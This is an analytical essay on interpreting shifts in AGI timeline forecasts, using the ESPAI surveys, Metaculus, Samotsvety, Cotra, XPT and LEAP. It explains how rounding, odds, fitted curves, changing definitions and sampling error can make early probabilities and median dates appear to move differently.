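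The earliest date in the 2023 ESPAI's questions about the probability of HLMI was 2033, ten years away, so any 2030 figure from that survey comes from the fitted curves. These can badly misrepresent the probability a respondent would give to early dates. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a curve with a worse fit than about 84% of the curves misses the respondent's 10% point by a factor of 13 in odds, which is enough to turn 10% into either 59% or less than 1%. Averaging hundreds of curves mostly removes such errors, but a single fitted curve is a poor guide to what that respondent would have answered about 2030.

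### Changes in small probabilities

Many forecasters still put the probability of AGI by 2030 at only a few percent, and the others' estimates should drift towards that range as the date approaches. When probabilities are this small, the reported size of a change depends on whether you subtract the old probability from the new one, divide the new by the old, or divide the new odds by the old odds.

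| Change | Difference | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 25% to 27% | 2 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% to 50% | 25 points | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 97% to 99% | 2 points | 1.02 | 3.1 |

A report can describe a rise from 1% to 3% as "up two points" or "tripled", and both are correct. The difference in points is the added probability of AGI by that date, so the first two rows show the same increase in risk for someone planning for it.

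The ratio of a forecaster's new odds to her old odds measures how strong the evidence was. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by the date than if it won't. Evidence strong enough to move her from 1% to 3% would move her from 25% to about 50%. On a chart with an ordinary percentage scale, the change from 1% to 3% would be barely visible.

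Rounding can distort the ratio between two small probabilities. If people answer in whole percentages, "1%" can mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and "3%" anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so an apparent tripling could be an increase by any factor from about 1.7 to 7. If they round to the nearest 5%, someone who moves from 2% to 3% will seem to have gone from 0% to 5%.

A ratio can't meaningfully describe a change from 0%. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median probability of full automation of labor within ten years was 0%. If the median rose to 1% in a later round, the increase would be one percentage point in absolute terms but infinite in relative terms. It could also come entirely from respondents who had always meant 0.5% and now rounded up instead of down.

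Asking for percentages may lead people to give answers that are too high for very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

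The effect on AGI questions could be far smaller, because most forecasters see AGI by 2030 as a much less remote possibility, and because the examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers. But a poll that changed its answer format between rounds could easily turn 1% into 3%, or 3% into 1%, without anyone changing their mind.

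## Researcher surveys from 2016 to 2024: large moves in the median, small moves in the 10% date

ESPAI has asked AI researchers about human-level AI in almost the same words since 2016, so you can compare its 10% and 50% dates across surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the 10% date moved only two. But the 10% date had much less room to move, because it was seven years away in 2022 and the 50% date was 38 years away. The results are therefore mostly evidence against the idea that researchers changed their minds about the distant future but hardly at all about the next few years.

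### What stayed the same between surveys

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round went to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 responded. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose address they could find. That round had 2,778 respondents, at least 73% of whom can't have taken part in 2022, so a shift between the two rounds is mostly a difference between two groups of people.

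The questions changed much less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes them as almost entirely identical every year, apart from additions and small updates. An earlier round accidentally used a 40-year horizon for the HLMI question instead of the 50 years used for the others, and the team kept the 40-year horizon so that the results would stay comparable.

The team has also kept averaging fitted gamma curves, so a change of pooling rule can't explain the shifts. But small differences in how the team cleans the data can change the result. The 2022 survey originally reported a 50% date of 2059 for HLMI, which Grace and colleagues later revised to 2060, though Portfolio.hu still uses 2059. The one-year shift in HLMI's 50% date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys therefore means very little.

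### The published dates

The table shows the combined forecasts from the first three surveys, as Grace and colleagues give them.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% date | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

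The 2016 counts are from before data cleaning. The comparison has no 90% dates. The nearest substitutes are the 80% dates in Adamczewski's reconstruction, which cover only the 2023 survey.

All four dates moved earlier from 2022 to 2023. As with HLMI, FAOL's 50% date moved much more than its 10% date, by 48 years compared with 13.

From 2016 to 2023, the 50% dates moved earlier, by 14 years for HLMI and 22 for FAOL, while the 10% dates moved later, by two years for HLMI and one for FAOL. Someone comparing the first survey with the third could therefore accurately report that researchers' forecasts for human-level AI had moved earlier, or that they had moved later, depending on which date they used.

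### How much room each date had to move

When researchers answered in October 2023, the previous survey's 10% date for HLMI was six years away, so it could move at most six years earlier. It moved two years earlier, while the 50% date, which was 37 years away, moved 13 years earlier. Both shifts were about a third of the time remaining.

| | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 if the date hadn't moved | Actual years away in 2023 | Total fall | Fall beyond the year that passed |
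|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% date | 7 | 6 | 4 | 43% | 33% |
| HLMI, 50% date | 38 | 37 | 24 | 37% | 35% |
| FAOL, 10% date | 28 | 27 | 14 | 50% | 48% |
| FAOL, 50% date | 142 | 141 | 93 | 35% | 34% |

The last column leaves out the year that passed between the surveys, which is about 14% of seven years but less than 1% of 142 years.

Suppose that researchers decided the remaining progress would take a fraction c less time than they had thought. A date that was w years away in the old survey would then move earlier by:

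c × (w − years between surveys)

With c at 35% and one year between surveys, a date 7 years away moves about 2 years and a date 38 years away moves about 13, which matches the actual changes in the HLMI forecasts. So a single change of opinion, applied evenly to the whole curve, is enough to produce a small shift in the 10% date and a large one in the median.

For FAOL, the formula predicts a move of about 9 years in the 10% date and 49 years in the median. The median moved 48 years, close to the prediction, but the 10% date moved 13, so the early part of the FAOL forecast changed proportionally more than the middle.

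These percentages are approximate because the published dates are whole years. If HLMI's 10% date was between 6.5 and 7.5 years away in 2022, and between 3.5 and 4.5 in 2023, the total fall was between 31% and 53%. The early date may therefore have moved slightly less than its proportional share or much more.

Comparing the probability of HLMI by a fixed date across surveys gives a similar answer, but you have to assume a shape for the curve. A lognormal curve works fairly well. One fitted to the 10% and 50% dates from 2023 reaches 20% in about 2030 and 80% in about 2101, close to Adamczewski's 2031 and 2110.

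A lognormal curve through the 2022 dates gives HLMI a 6% chance by 2027 and a 38% chance by 2047. The 2023 survey gave 10% and 50% for the same dates. The chance by 2047 rose by three times as many percentage points as the chance by 2027, but the odds rose by a factor of about 1.7 for both dates. If you join the 2022 points with straight lines instead, the 2022 estimates are 7% and 33%, and the odds rise by factors of about 1.4 and 2. The comparison is too rough to show which end of the forecast moved more, but with either method the chance of HLMI by 2027 rose by at least two-fifths.

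### Nearer tasks moved less

Answers to some of the survey's other questions fit better with the idea that near-term views changed little. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

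If the waits for these tasks had also shrunk by a third, an average move of one year would mean that a typical task was only about four years away in 2022. Most tasks were probably further off than that, though researchers in 2023 expected nearly all of them within ten years. So the forecasts for concrete tasks probably moved less than the HLMI forecast did, even in proportion to the length of the wait.

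The range is even wider for the occupation questions. Excluding the most extreme answers, the average 50% forecast among researchers who answered in years hardly changed for automating truck driving but fell by about 22 years for automating AI research.

The result for HLMI still stands despite this. The 10% date for HLMI reflects a small chance of an enormous achievement soon, whereas the task forecasts are for when a much smaller achievement becomes as likely as not. A researcher could keep her laundry forecast unchanged and still think HLMI had become more likely to arrive within a few years.

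### Why the 10% dates moved later after 2016

The opposite movements between 2016 and 2023 need a different explanation. In 2016, the 10% date for HLMI was nine years away. Seven of those years passed without HLMI, which by itself should have moved the dates later.

We can estimate the shift by drawing a lognormal curve through the 2016 dates and ruling out arrival in the first seven years. For HLMI, this removes about 7% of the probability, so the new 10% date is 2029, when the old curve reached about 16%. The table repeats the calculation for the other dates.

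| | 2016 forecast | 2016 forecast after seven years without arrival | Actual 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% date | 2061 | 2066 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% date | 2036 | 2039 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% date | 2138 | 2143 | 2116 |

All four dates in the last column are earlier than the ones in the middle column. The 10% dates moved later on the calendar, but by less than they would have if researchers had learned nothing in seven years except that human-level AI hadn't arrived. (The middle column depends on the curve. Straight lines between the 2016 points would put HLMI's 10% date in 2031 instead of 2029, which makes the 2023 forecast look earlier still.)

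Between 2016 and 2023, the waits for a 10% and a 50% chance of both HLMI and FAOL became shorter. For HLMI, the 10% wait fell from 9 years to 4, and the 50% wait fell from 45 to 24. For FAOL, the 10% wait fell from 20 years to 14, and the 50% wait fell from 122 to 93.

The ratio of years until the 50% date to years until the 10% date also stayed fairly steady. For HLMI, it was 5 in 2016, 5.4 in 2022 and 6 in 2023. For FAOL, it was 6.1, 5.1 and 6.6 in the same years. If near-term views had stayed fixed while the median came closer, the ratio would have fallen sharply. For example, HLMI's ratio would have been 3.4 if its 10% date had still been seven years away when its median was 24 years away.

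### Could the shifts be noise?

Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 with Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after setting aside the highest and lowest answers in each, so a few "never" answers can't distort the result. They ran the test on researchers who had given years for a 50% chance.

For HLMI, the trimmed average fell by about 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4, p < 0.0001). For FAOL, it fell by 37.5 years, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62 and a p-value of 0.0052. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference at least that large would appear in about one in 200 pairs of surveys.

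The same test on the 32 tasks showed seven significant shifts at the 5% level, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two.

None of these tests covers the 10% dates or the shifts since 2016, but a rough calculation can put an upper limit on the sampling error. The combined curve averages people's probabilities, so its standard error (the typical gap between a sample's average and the true one) is at most 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people. It reaches that limit only if half of them say 0% and half say 100%. The limit is 1.2 points for 1,714 people and 5.1 points for 97.

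To turn points into years, divide by how many points the curve gains each year near its median. A flat curve turns a small error in probability into a large error in the date. Using lognormal curves for the slopes gives these standard errors:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% date | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| FAOL, 50% date | 22 years | 16 years | 6 years |

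The figures are somewhat cautious because they assume the greatest possible disagreement. That assumption is nearly accurate for FAOL, since many respondents' curves are near 0% or 100% at the relevant dates.

The combined error for a shift between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. HLMI's 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is about four times its combined error of 3 years. FAOL's 48-year shift is almost three times its combined error of 17 years, which agrees well with the formal test.

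The comparison with 2016 is weaker. HLMI's 14-year move is about three times its error, but FAOL's 22-year move is no bigger than its error of 23 years. The one-year move in FAOL's 10% date is even smaller relative to its uncertainty. So the survey's most striking result for FAOL, a median that moved earlier while the 10% date moved later, may be an accident of who answered in 2016, when there were only 97 respondents.

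The change in the early tail for HLMI is better supported, though less so than the change in the median. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the chance of HLMI by 2027 rose from 6% or 7% to 10%. For probabilities this low, the largest possible combined error is about 1.4 points, so the rise is two to three times the error. The early date for FAOL moved 13 years instead of the predicted 9 or so, but its combined error is over 4 years, so the excess could easily be chance.

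### Different people, or different opinions?

Sampling error calculations assume that each survey draws from the same population. The switch from two venues to six in 2023 could violate that assumption. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked. This is the right comparison, but they don't list which questions they checked.

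The mix of respondents may also have changed in other ways. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, the biggest demographic difference in timing that the team reports. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points between surveys, the combined date would probably have moved about two years earlier (a fifth of 11). Even if everyone in the later sample came from this group, that change wouldn't be enough to explain the whole 13-year shift.

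Some groups were also less likely to answer. In 2023, people working in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. This could make the dates wrong in every survey without affecting the change between surveys, if the same groups are underrepresented to the same extent each time.

In the published graph, the band of sampling error around the average curve is much thinner in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn in a note to the graph that this doesn't mean agreement grew. Nearly four times as many people answered about HLMI in 2023, and four times as many people would make the band half as wide even if they disagreed as much as before. Respondents didn't report a consensus either. When the survey asked some of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said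 "a lot".

### Forty-nine researchers who answered twice

The surest way to rule out a change in the mix of respondents is to ask the same people again. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. After exclusions, they could match 49 respondents to their 2016 answers to the same HLMI question.

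As a group, these 49 had moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they expected had grown from 46 years in 2016 to 57 years in 2019. But Zhang and colleagues found that the change wasn't statistically significant, probably because the group was so small. By the rough method above, the 50% date for 49 people has a standard error of about ten years in each survey. Asking the same people twice should reduce the error in the difference, though perhaps not by enough to make a 14-year move significant.

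The team also surveyed 289 researchers who were new to the study, and their 50% date was 2060. The 2016 answers, combined in the same way, give 2058. However, the two groups answered different questions. The new respondents forecast when machines could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the 2016 respondents forecast when machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply. Because the newer milestone is easier, the almost unchanged date could mean that opinion had shifted later, as it did among the 49.

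Zhang and colleagues also combined the forecasts differently from ESPAI, so their 10% and 50% dates don't belong in the same series as ESPAI's. They took the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters across respondents, then drew a single curve from those medians. This method gives a 50% date of 2058 for the 2016 survey, compared with 2061 in ESPAI's series. The choice of method therefore moves the date by three years, more than the two-year change that the study reports between 2016 and 2019. The combined curve is also steeper than an average of the respondents' curves, so its 10% date would tend to be later.

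Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier, while the date for human-level AI stayed the same or moved later. In 2016, researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059. In 2019, they gave 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect new language models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Between 2022 and 2023, the largest moves were in the distant dates. In both periods, the median for HLMI isn't a substitute for researchers' views about the next few years.

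### The survey of December 2024

The fourth ESPAI went to 19,874 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Portfolio.hu reports that about 10% replied, down from 15% the year before, and that 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

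The 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042, and the 50% date for FAOL moved 18 years earlier, from 2116 to 2098. The two shifts are similar as a share of the time remaining. Measured from 2024, the old dates were 23 and 92 years away, so the remaining time fell by 22% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL.

In the previous round, the forecast wait also shrank at nearly the same rate for both questions, by 35% for HLMI and 34% for FAOL. The difference between "five years sooner" and "18 years sooner" comes almost entirely from how far away the dates were to begin with.

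How far these moves exceed sampling error depends on how many people answered each question. If the shares of respondents answering each question were the same as in 2023, the combined standard errors would be roughly a year and a half for HLMI and nine years for FAOL. HLMI's move would then be well beyond its standard error, and FAOL's would be about twice its standard error.

Portfolio.hu gives only the 50% dates, so it's unclear whether the 10% date again moved less. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by a quarter, from 24 years in 2023 to 18 in 2024. If the wait for a 10% chance also fell by a quarter, from four years to three, the 10% date stayed at 2027. A headline based on the median would then report a shift of five years, and one based on the 10% date would report none, although both waits had shrunk by the same proportion. The wait for a 10% chance shortened unless the 10% date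 moved to 2028 or later.

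## Platforms, panels and forecasting groups: where early probabilities and medians parted

Researcher surveys are usually a year or more apart and mostly reach different people each time. Forecasting platforms and small groups can update more often, so they seem a better place to look for a change in near-term views that the median doesn't show. But no series with an unchanged question shows a sharp rise in the chance of AGI soon while the median barely moved. The closest cases mostly reflect the passing of time or a change in the definition of AGI. Cases where an early date stayed the same while the median moved are easier to find.

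### Metaculus' harder question

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks for the date of an easier milestone. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) asks about a harder one, using the four-part definition that includes robotics. The table shows the combined forecast for the harder question. The last column is estimated by linear interpolation between the published dates.

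| Date of forecast | 25% date | Median date | 75% date | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before February 2025 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 | 45% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 52% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 37% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 51% |

(The undated row comes from a Metaculus page with 1,421 forecasters, compared with 1,499 in February 2025.)

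The 25% date moved in the same direction as the median every time, but by fewer years. On Metaculus, in the year to October 2026, the 25% date moved about six months earlier, the median more than two and a half years earlier, and the 75% date almost nine years earlier. But the wait until each date roughly halved, falling from 35 months to 17 for the 25% date, from 7.6 years to 4.0 for the median, and from 19.6 years to 10.0 for the 75% date. The early and middle waits for HLMI in ESPAI had also shrunk by similar proportions.

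The same thing happened during the crowd's bigger move a few years earlier. Epoch AI recorded the harder question's forecast in October 2022, when 314 people had answered. It gave a 10% chance by 2025, a 29% chance by 2030 and a median of 2039, which puts the 25% date at about 2029. By February 2025 the median was nine years earlier and the 25% date only two or so. Yet both waits had fallen by roughly 70 to 75%. (Some values in Epoch AI's table come from a fitted curve, so the 25% date could be off by a year.)

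If you compare only the February 2025 and October 2026 forecasts, the shifts in the 25% date and the median differ more. The 25% date moved almost a year and a half later, from October 2026 to March 2028, while the median moved only seven months later. A reader might conclude that the crowd had come to see very early AGI as less likely but had otherwise changed its views little.

But the February 2025 crowd had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the next 20 months, and it hadn't arrived. Someone who kept that forecast and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived would, by late October 2026, have had a 25% date in mid-2029 and a median in 2034. The crowd's actual 25% date was more than a year earlier than that, and its median was more than three years earlier. By both measures, the crowd had become more optimistic about how soon AGI would come.

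The size of the reported shift also depends on the starting month. 80,000 Hours reported that the 25% date (now 2029) and the median (now 2033) both moved two years later over the year to February 2026. Starting from the April 2030 median in the table, the median's shift would be about three years.

### The easier question, and a 25% date in the past

Metaculus' easier question called its milestone AGI in an earlier version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to pass a Turing test, score well on a language-reasoning test and on the math section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. A typical college-educated person could do these tasks, and none needs a robot body.

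The median for this question fell furthest in its early years. It was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The forecast's range is easier to follow in more recent years.

| Date of forecast | 25% date | Median date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before July 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 30 March 2032 |
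| July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

Between the undated Metaculus forecast and the one shown in July 2025, the median moved more than five months earlier and the 75% date almost two years earlier. The 25% date moved by only three days, so a chart of it would have looked flat, even though the wait until that date had become shorter.

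Over the next 14 months, from August 2025 to October 2026, the 25% date on Metaculus moved eight months later, the median moved four and a half months later, and the 75% date moved seven months earlier. Comparing only the endpoints hides a reversal in the median, which had reached August 2028 in July 2026 and then moved almost a year earlier by October. Over the same three months, the harder question's median moved about two years earlier, from October 2032 to November 2030.

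In the October 2026 row, the crowd's 25% date on 26 October was 23 September, which had already passed. Taken literally, the forecast implied a more than 25% chance that the milestone had already been reached, even though the question was still open.

Old forecasts may be part of the reason. This question runs from January 2020 to January 2200, so under Metaculus' default 10% rule a forecast can remain active for 18 years without being updated. Forecasts of "2025" that were never updated may still be pulling the 25% date earlier.

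Some forecasters may also have put probability on past dates deliberately. Under the older wording, the question resolves to the date when developers first publicly described the system, even if judges only later agree that it qualifies. A forecaster who thinks an existing system will eventually qualify should therefore put probability on past dates.

If some people expect a backdated answer, the published dates can stand. But if everyone agrees that the milestone hasn't been reached, about 27% of the probability is on dates that have already passed and should be spread over future dates. Linear interpolation between the published dates then puts the 25% date in July 2027 and the median in November 2028, more than a year later than the published median. The August 2025 forecast may have had a milder form of this problem, since it implied a one-in-four chance of weak AGI within about four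 months.

The 25% date on this question is a poor measure of what the crowd currently thinks about the next year or two. The 25% date on the harder question is more useful because it was still 17 months away.

### Eight forecasters and two ways to combine them

In September 2022, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Four months later, eight members gave it a 31% chance by 2030, a 63% chance by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. The date by which the group saw roughly a one-in-three chance therefore moved from 2042 to 2030.

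If the two surveys were comparable, the early part of the forecast would have changed far more than the chance by 2100, which rose only eight points. But they defined AGI differently. In 2022, AGI had to transform the world about as much as cheap AI that could replace all human labor. In 2023, it had to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to identify the AI as it competes with well-informed humans who can consult experts. Samotsvety asked members to follow the spirit of that definition, but it still sounds easier to meet than the 2022 one.

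The group attributed the change to more time spent thinking, less reliance on base rates, and experience with the latest AI systems. It didn't mention the definition. All of these may have contributed, but nobody can separate their effects because the group did not ask the old question again. The 2022 survey also included no median date or figure for 2030.

The group also changed how it combined answers, though this mattered less. In 2022 it dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of odds. In 2023 it used plain averages for its headline figures, which gave 31% by 2030. The geometric mean of odds would have given 30%.

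The 2023 forecasts are more useful for comparing forecasters, because Samotsvety published all eight. Four of them show that an early date can predict the median poorly.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Chance by 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2028 | 39% | 2034 |
| F6 | 2025 | 40% | 2035 |
| F4 | 2025 | 26% | 2039 |
| F9 | 2026 | 23% | 2060 |

Of the eight forecasters, F1 was the most sceptical by 10% date (the latest) and the least sceptical by median (the earliest). F4 and F9 gave probabilities of AGI by 2030 that were only three percentage points apart, but their medians were 21 years apart.

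If F9 had adopted F4's forecast, F9's median would have moved two decades, but their chance of AGI by 2030 would hardly have changed. The January 2023 figures don't rule out the opposite update, in which a forecaster raises their near-term chance a lot and keeps the same median, though no two of these eight forecasters differ in quite that way.

Epoch AI then combined the same eight forecasts another way, by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds at each date.

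| Combined forecast | Samotsvety's averages | Epoch AI's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2026 | 2024 |
| Chance by 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| Median date | 2041 | 2043 |
| Chance by 2100 | 81% | 89% |
| 90% date | 2164 | 2104 |

Both columns summarize the same eight forecasters' opinions, but in the second the 10% date is two years earlier, the chance by 2030 is lower, and the median is two years later. None of the eight gave a 10% date before 2025, so the second column's 2024 date must come from the fitted curves. The 90% dates are 60 years apart, partly because two forecasters said they would never reach 90% and Samotsvety left them out of the average for that date.

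A reader who took the first column as the old forecast and the second as an update would conclude that AGI had become more likely to arrive very soon but less likely to arrive by 2030. An early quantile date taken from a fitted curve can easily be off by as much as the shift someone wants to measure.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts come closer to a fair test because the same person gave both an early probability and a median on two occasions. Cotra, an AI forecaster, is known for a 2020 model called "biological anchors", which estimates when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model compares that computation with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime.

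In 2020, Cotra's own estimates were a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of 2050. She gave new estimates in 2022.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% date | 2036 | 2030 |
| Median date | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The middle of her forecast moved more than the early part when measured in dates, but less when measured in probabilities. Her median moved ten years earlier, while her 15% date moved only six. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose 20 points, compared with ten points for TAI by 2050. Her odds of TAI by 2036 roughly tripled, and her odds of TAI by 2050 grew by half.

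Between 2020 and 2022, the wait until the early date fell by half, from 16 years to about 8, and the wait until the median date fell by two-fifths, from 30 years to about 18. The early wait shrank by a slightly larger proportion, but the median date also moved ten years earlier, so reporting only the median would still have shown most of the shift.

The definition also changed here. Epoch AI notes that one of Cotra's reasons for the update was that she now required less of an AI before calling it transformative. Some of the shift therefore comes from the looser definition, and her figures don't show how much.

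The newer forecast also rises unevenly. It gains nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but only one point a year over the following decade. If rounding caused that slowdown, her real probability by 2050 may have been higher than 60%, and the later part of the forecast would have moved more than it seems. Epoch AI's table gives her a 10% date of 2026, so her probability rises by only five points from 2026 to 2030 and then by 20 over the next six years. She probably didn't intend the slower rise in the late 2020s.

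The size of the shift depends on which 2020 forecast is used as the baseline. According to Epoch AI's summary, the biological anchors model gave an 8% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median of 2052. Compared with those figures, the 2022 update raised the probability by 2030 by seven percentage points and moved the median 12 years earlier. But the model estimated when someone could afford to train TAI, not when someone would. Cotra expected it to overstate the chance of TAI in the near term and understate it in the long term.

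Her later forecasts are harder to compare. One, for a weaker milestone than TAI, gave a 25% probability by about 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so the probabilities at both dates rose roughly fivefold. The similarity between the two increases may be a coincidence, because the milestones differed and the 2020 model was about affordability.

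### The 2022 superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various dangers over four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports two sets of their forecasts about AGI. The first is the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by a certain year that AGI exists, and the second is the date of "advanced AI", which has to pass a two-hour Turing test and some other tests.

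| Group | AGI affirmed by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

All figures are medians. Early probabilities and medians diverge in the two expert rows, but not in the time series. AI experts gave AGI by 2030 three times the probability that experts in general did, but the two groups' 2050 figures and median dates for advanced AI were nearly the same. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the example is weak.

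The tournament's forecasts ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A straight line between their tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% for that year. Comparing these two numbers suggests that they became far more sceptical around the time ChatGPT came out.

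Superforecasters very likely didn't change their minds between the Bostrom question and the follow-up. The follow-up defined AGI by its effect on the economy, had no prizes or team discussion, and drew 78 superforecasters, compared with about 30 on the Bostrom question. Answers within the follow-up were also not very consistent. Only 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Hadshar found that people gave later forecasts when the survey asked about AGI directly.

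A comparison with LEAP's 2026 answers points in the opposite direction. Its superforecasters' median answers imply about a 40% chance that most panelists will agree by 2047 that AGI exists, and an 80% chance that they will before 2100. The tournament's figures were 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, so the chance by mid-century has about doubled while the chance by 2100 has hardly moved. But LEAP's question concerns the view of a panel rather than of one philosopher, uses its own definition of AGI, and was answered by a different group of superforecasters. The 40% also depends on multiplying the medians from two questions.

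For a proper comparison, researchers would have to ask the same people the Bostrom question again, with the same dates, and report only those who answered both times. They would also have to include team discussion again or compare the new answers with those people gave before their first discussion. The spread of superforecasters' answers to the question shrank by 42% during the tournament, so discussion evidently changed their answers.

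Even then, the 2030 figure would be hard to compare, because rounding alone could move a median of 1% from about 30 people.

Definitions also affect comparisons between groups. 80,000 Hours ranks several groups by their 25% dates. It lists 2027 for Metaculus in January 2025 and 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters, and says both used the same definition. According to Hadshar, the tournament's milestone was easier because it included only some of the criteria in Metaculus' harder milestone. With matching criteria, the 20-year gap would presumably have been wider, though two years of AI news also separate the forecasts.

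### The same experts, nine months apart

LEAP has one repeated question that avoids many of these problems, although it asks about AI's impact instead of a date for AGI. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of impact that AI might reach by 2040. The levels come from the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, Level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and Level 10 a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

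The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. It summarized the change in several ways, which give quite different impressions.

| Result | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|
| Experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 | Experts became slightly more impressed |
| The share of experts whose most likely level was 8 rose from 38% to 53% | A large group changed its mind, and "century" became the majority view |
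| 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast | Hardly anyone changed much |
| 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one | Big changes nearly cancelled out |

An expert's most likely level can change after a tiny update. If she gives 34% to Level 7 and 33% to Level 8, moving two points from Level 7 to Level 8 makes a technology of the century her most likely outcome but raises her average by only 0.02. If many experts were close to a tie in 2025, the jump from 38% to 53% could reflect only small updates. The share also doesn't show which direction experts moved, since some could have come down from Level 9.

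One level is a wide margin on this scale, so the 74% is weak evidence that panelists' views were stable. A panelist whose average rose from 7.1 to 8.0 would count as staying within one level, despite moving almost all the way from the level of credit cards to that of electricity.

An average can hide a change in the probability of extreme outcomes. A forecaster who moves ten percentage points of probability from Level 8 to Level 10 raises her average level by 0.20, the same as the experts' shift. So does one who moves 20 points from Level 7 to Level 8. If both started with 5% on Level 10, at which AI rivals the rise of humans, the first now gives it 15% and the second still gives it 5%. In 2026 experts gave Level 10 an average probability of 11%. For anyone interested in the most extreme outcomes, the change in that figure since 2025 would be more informative than the average level.

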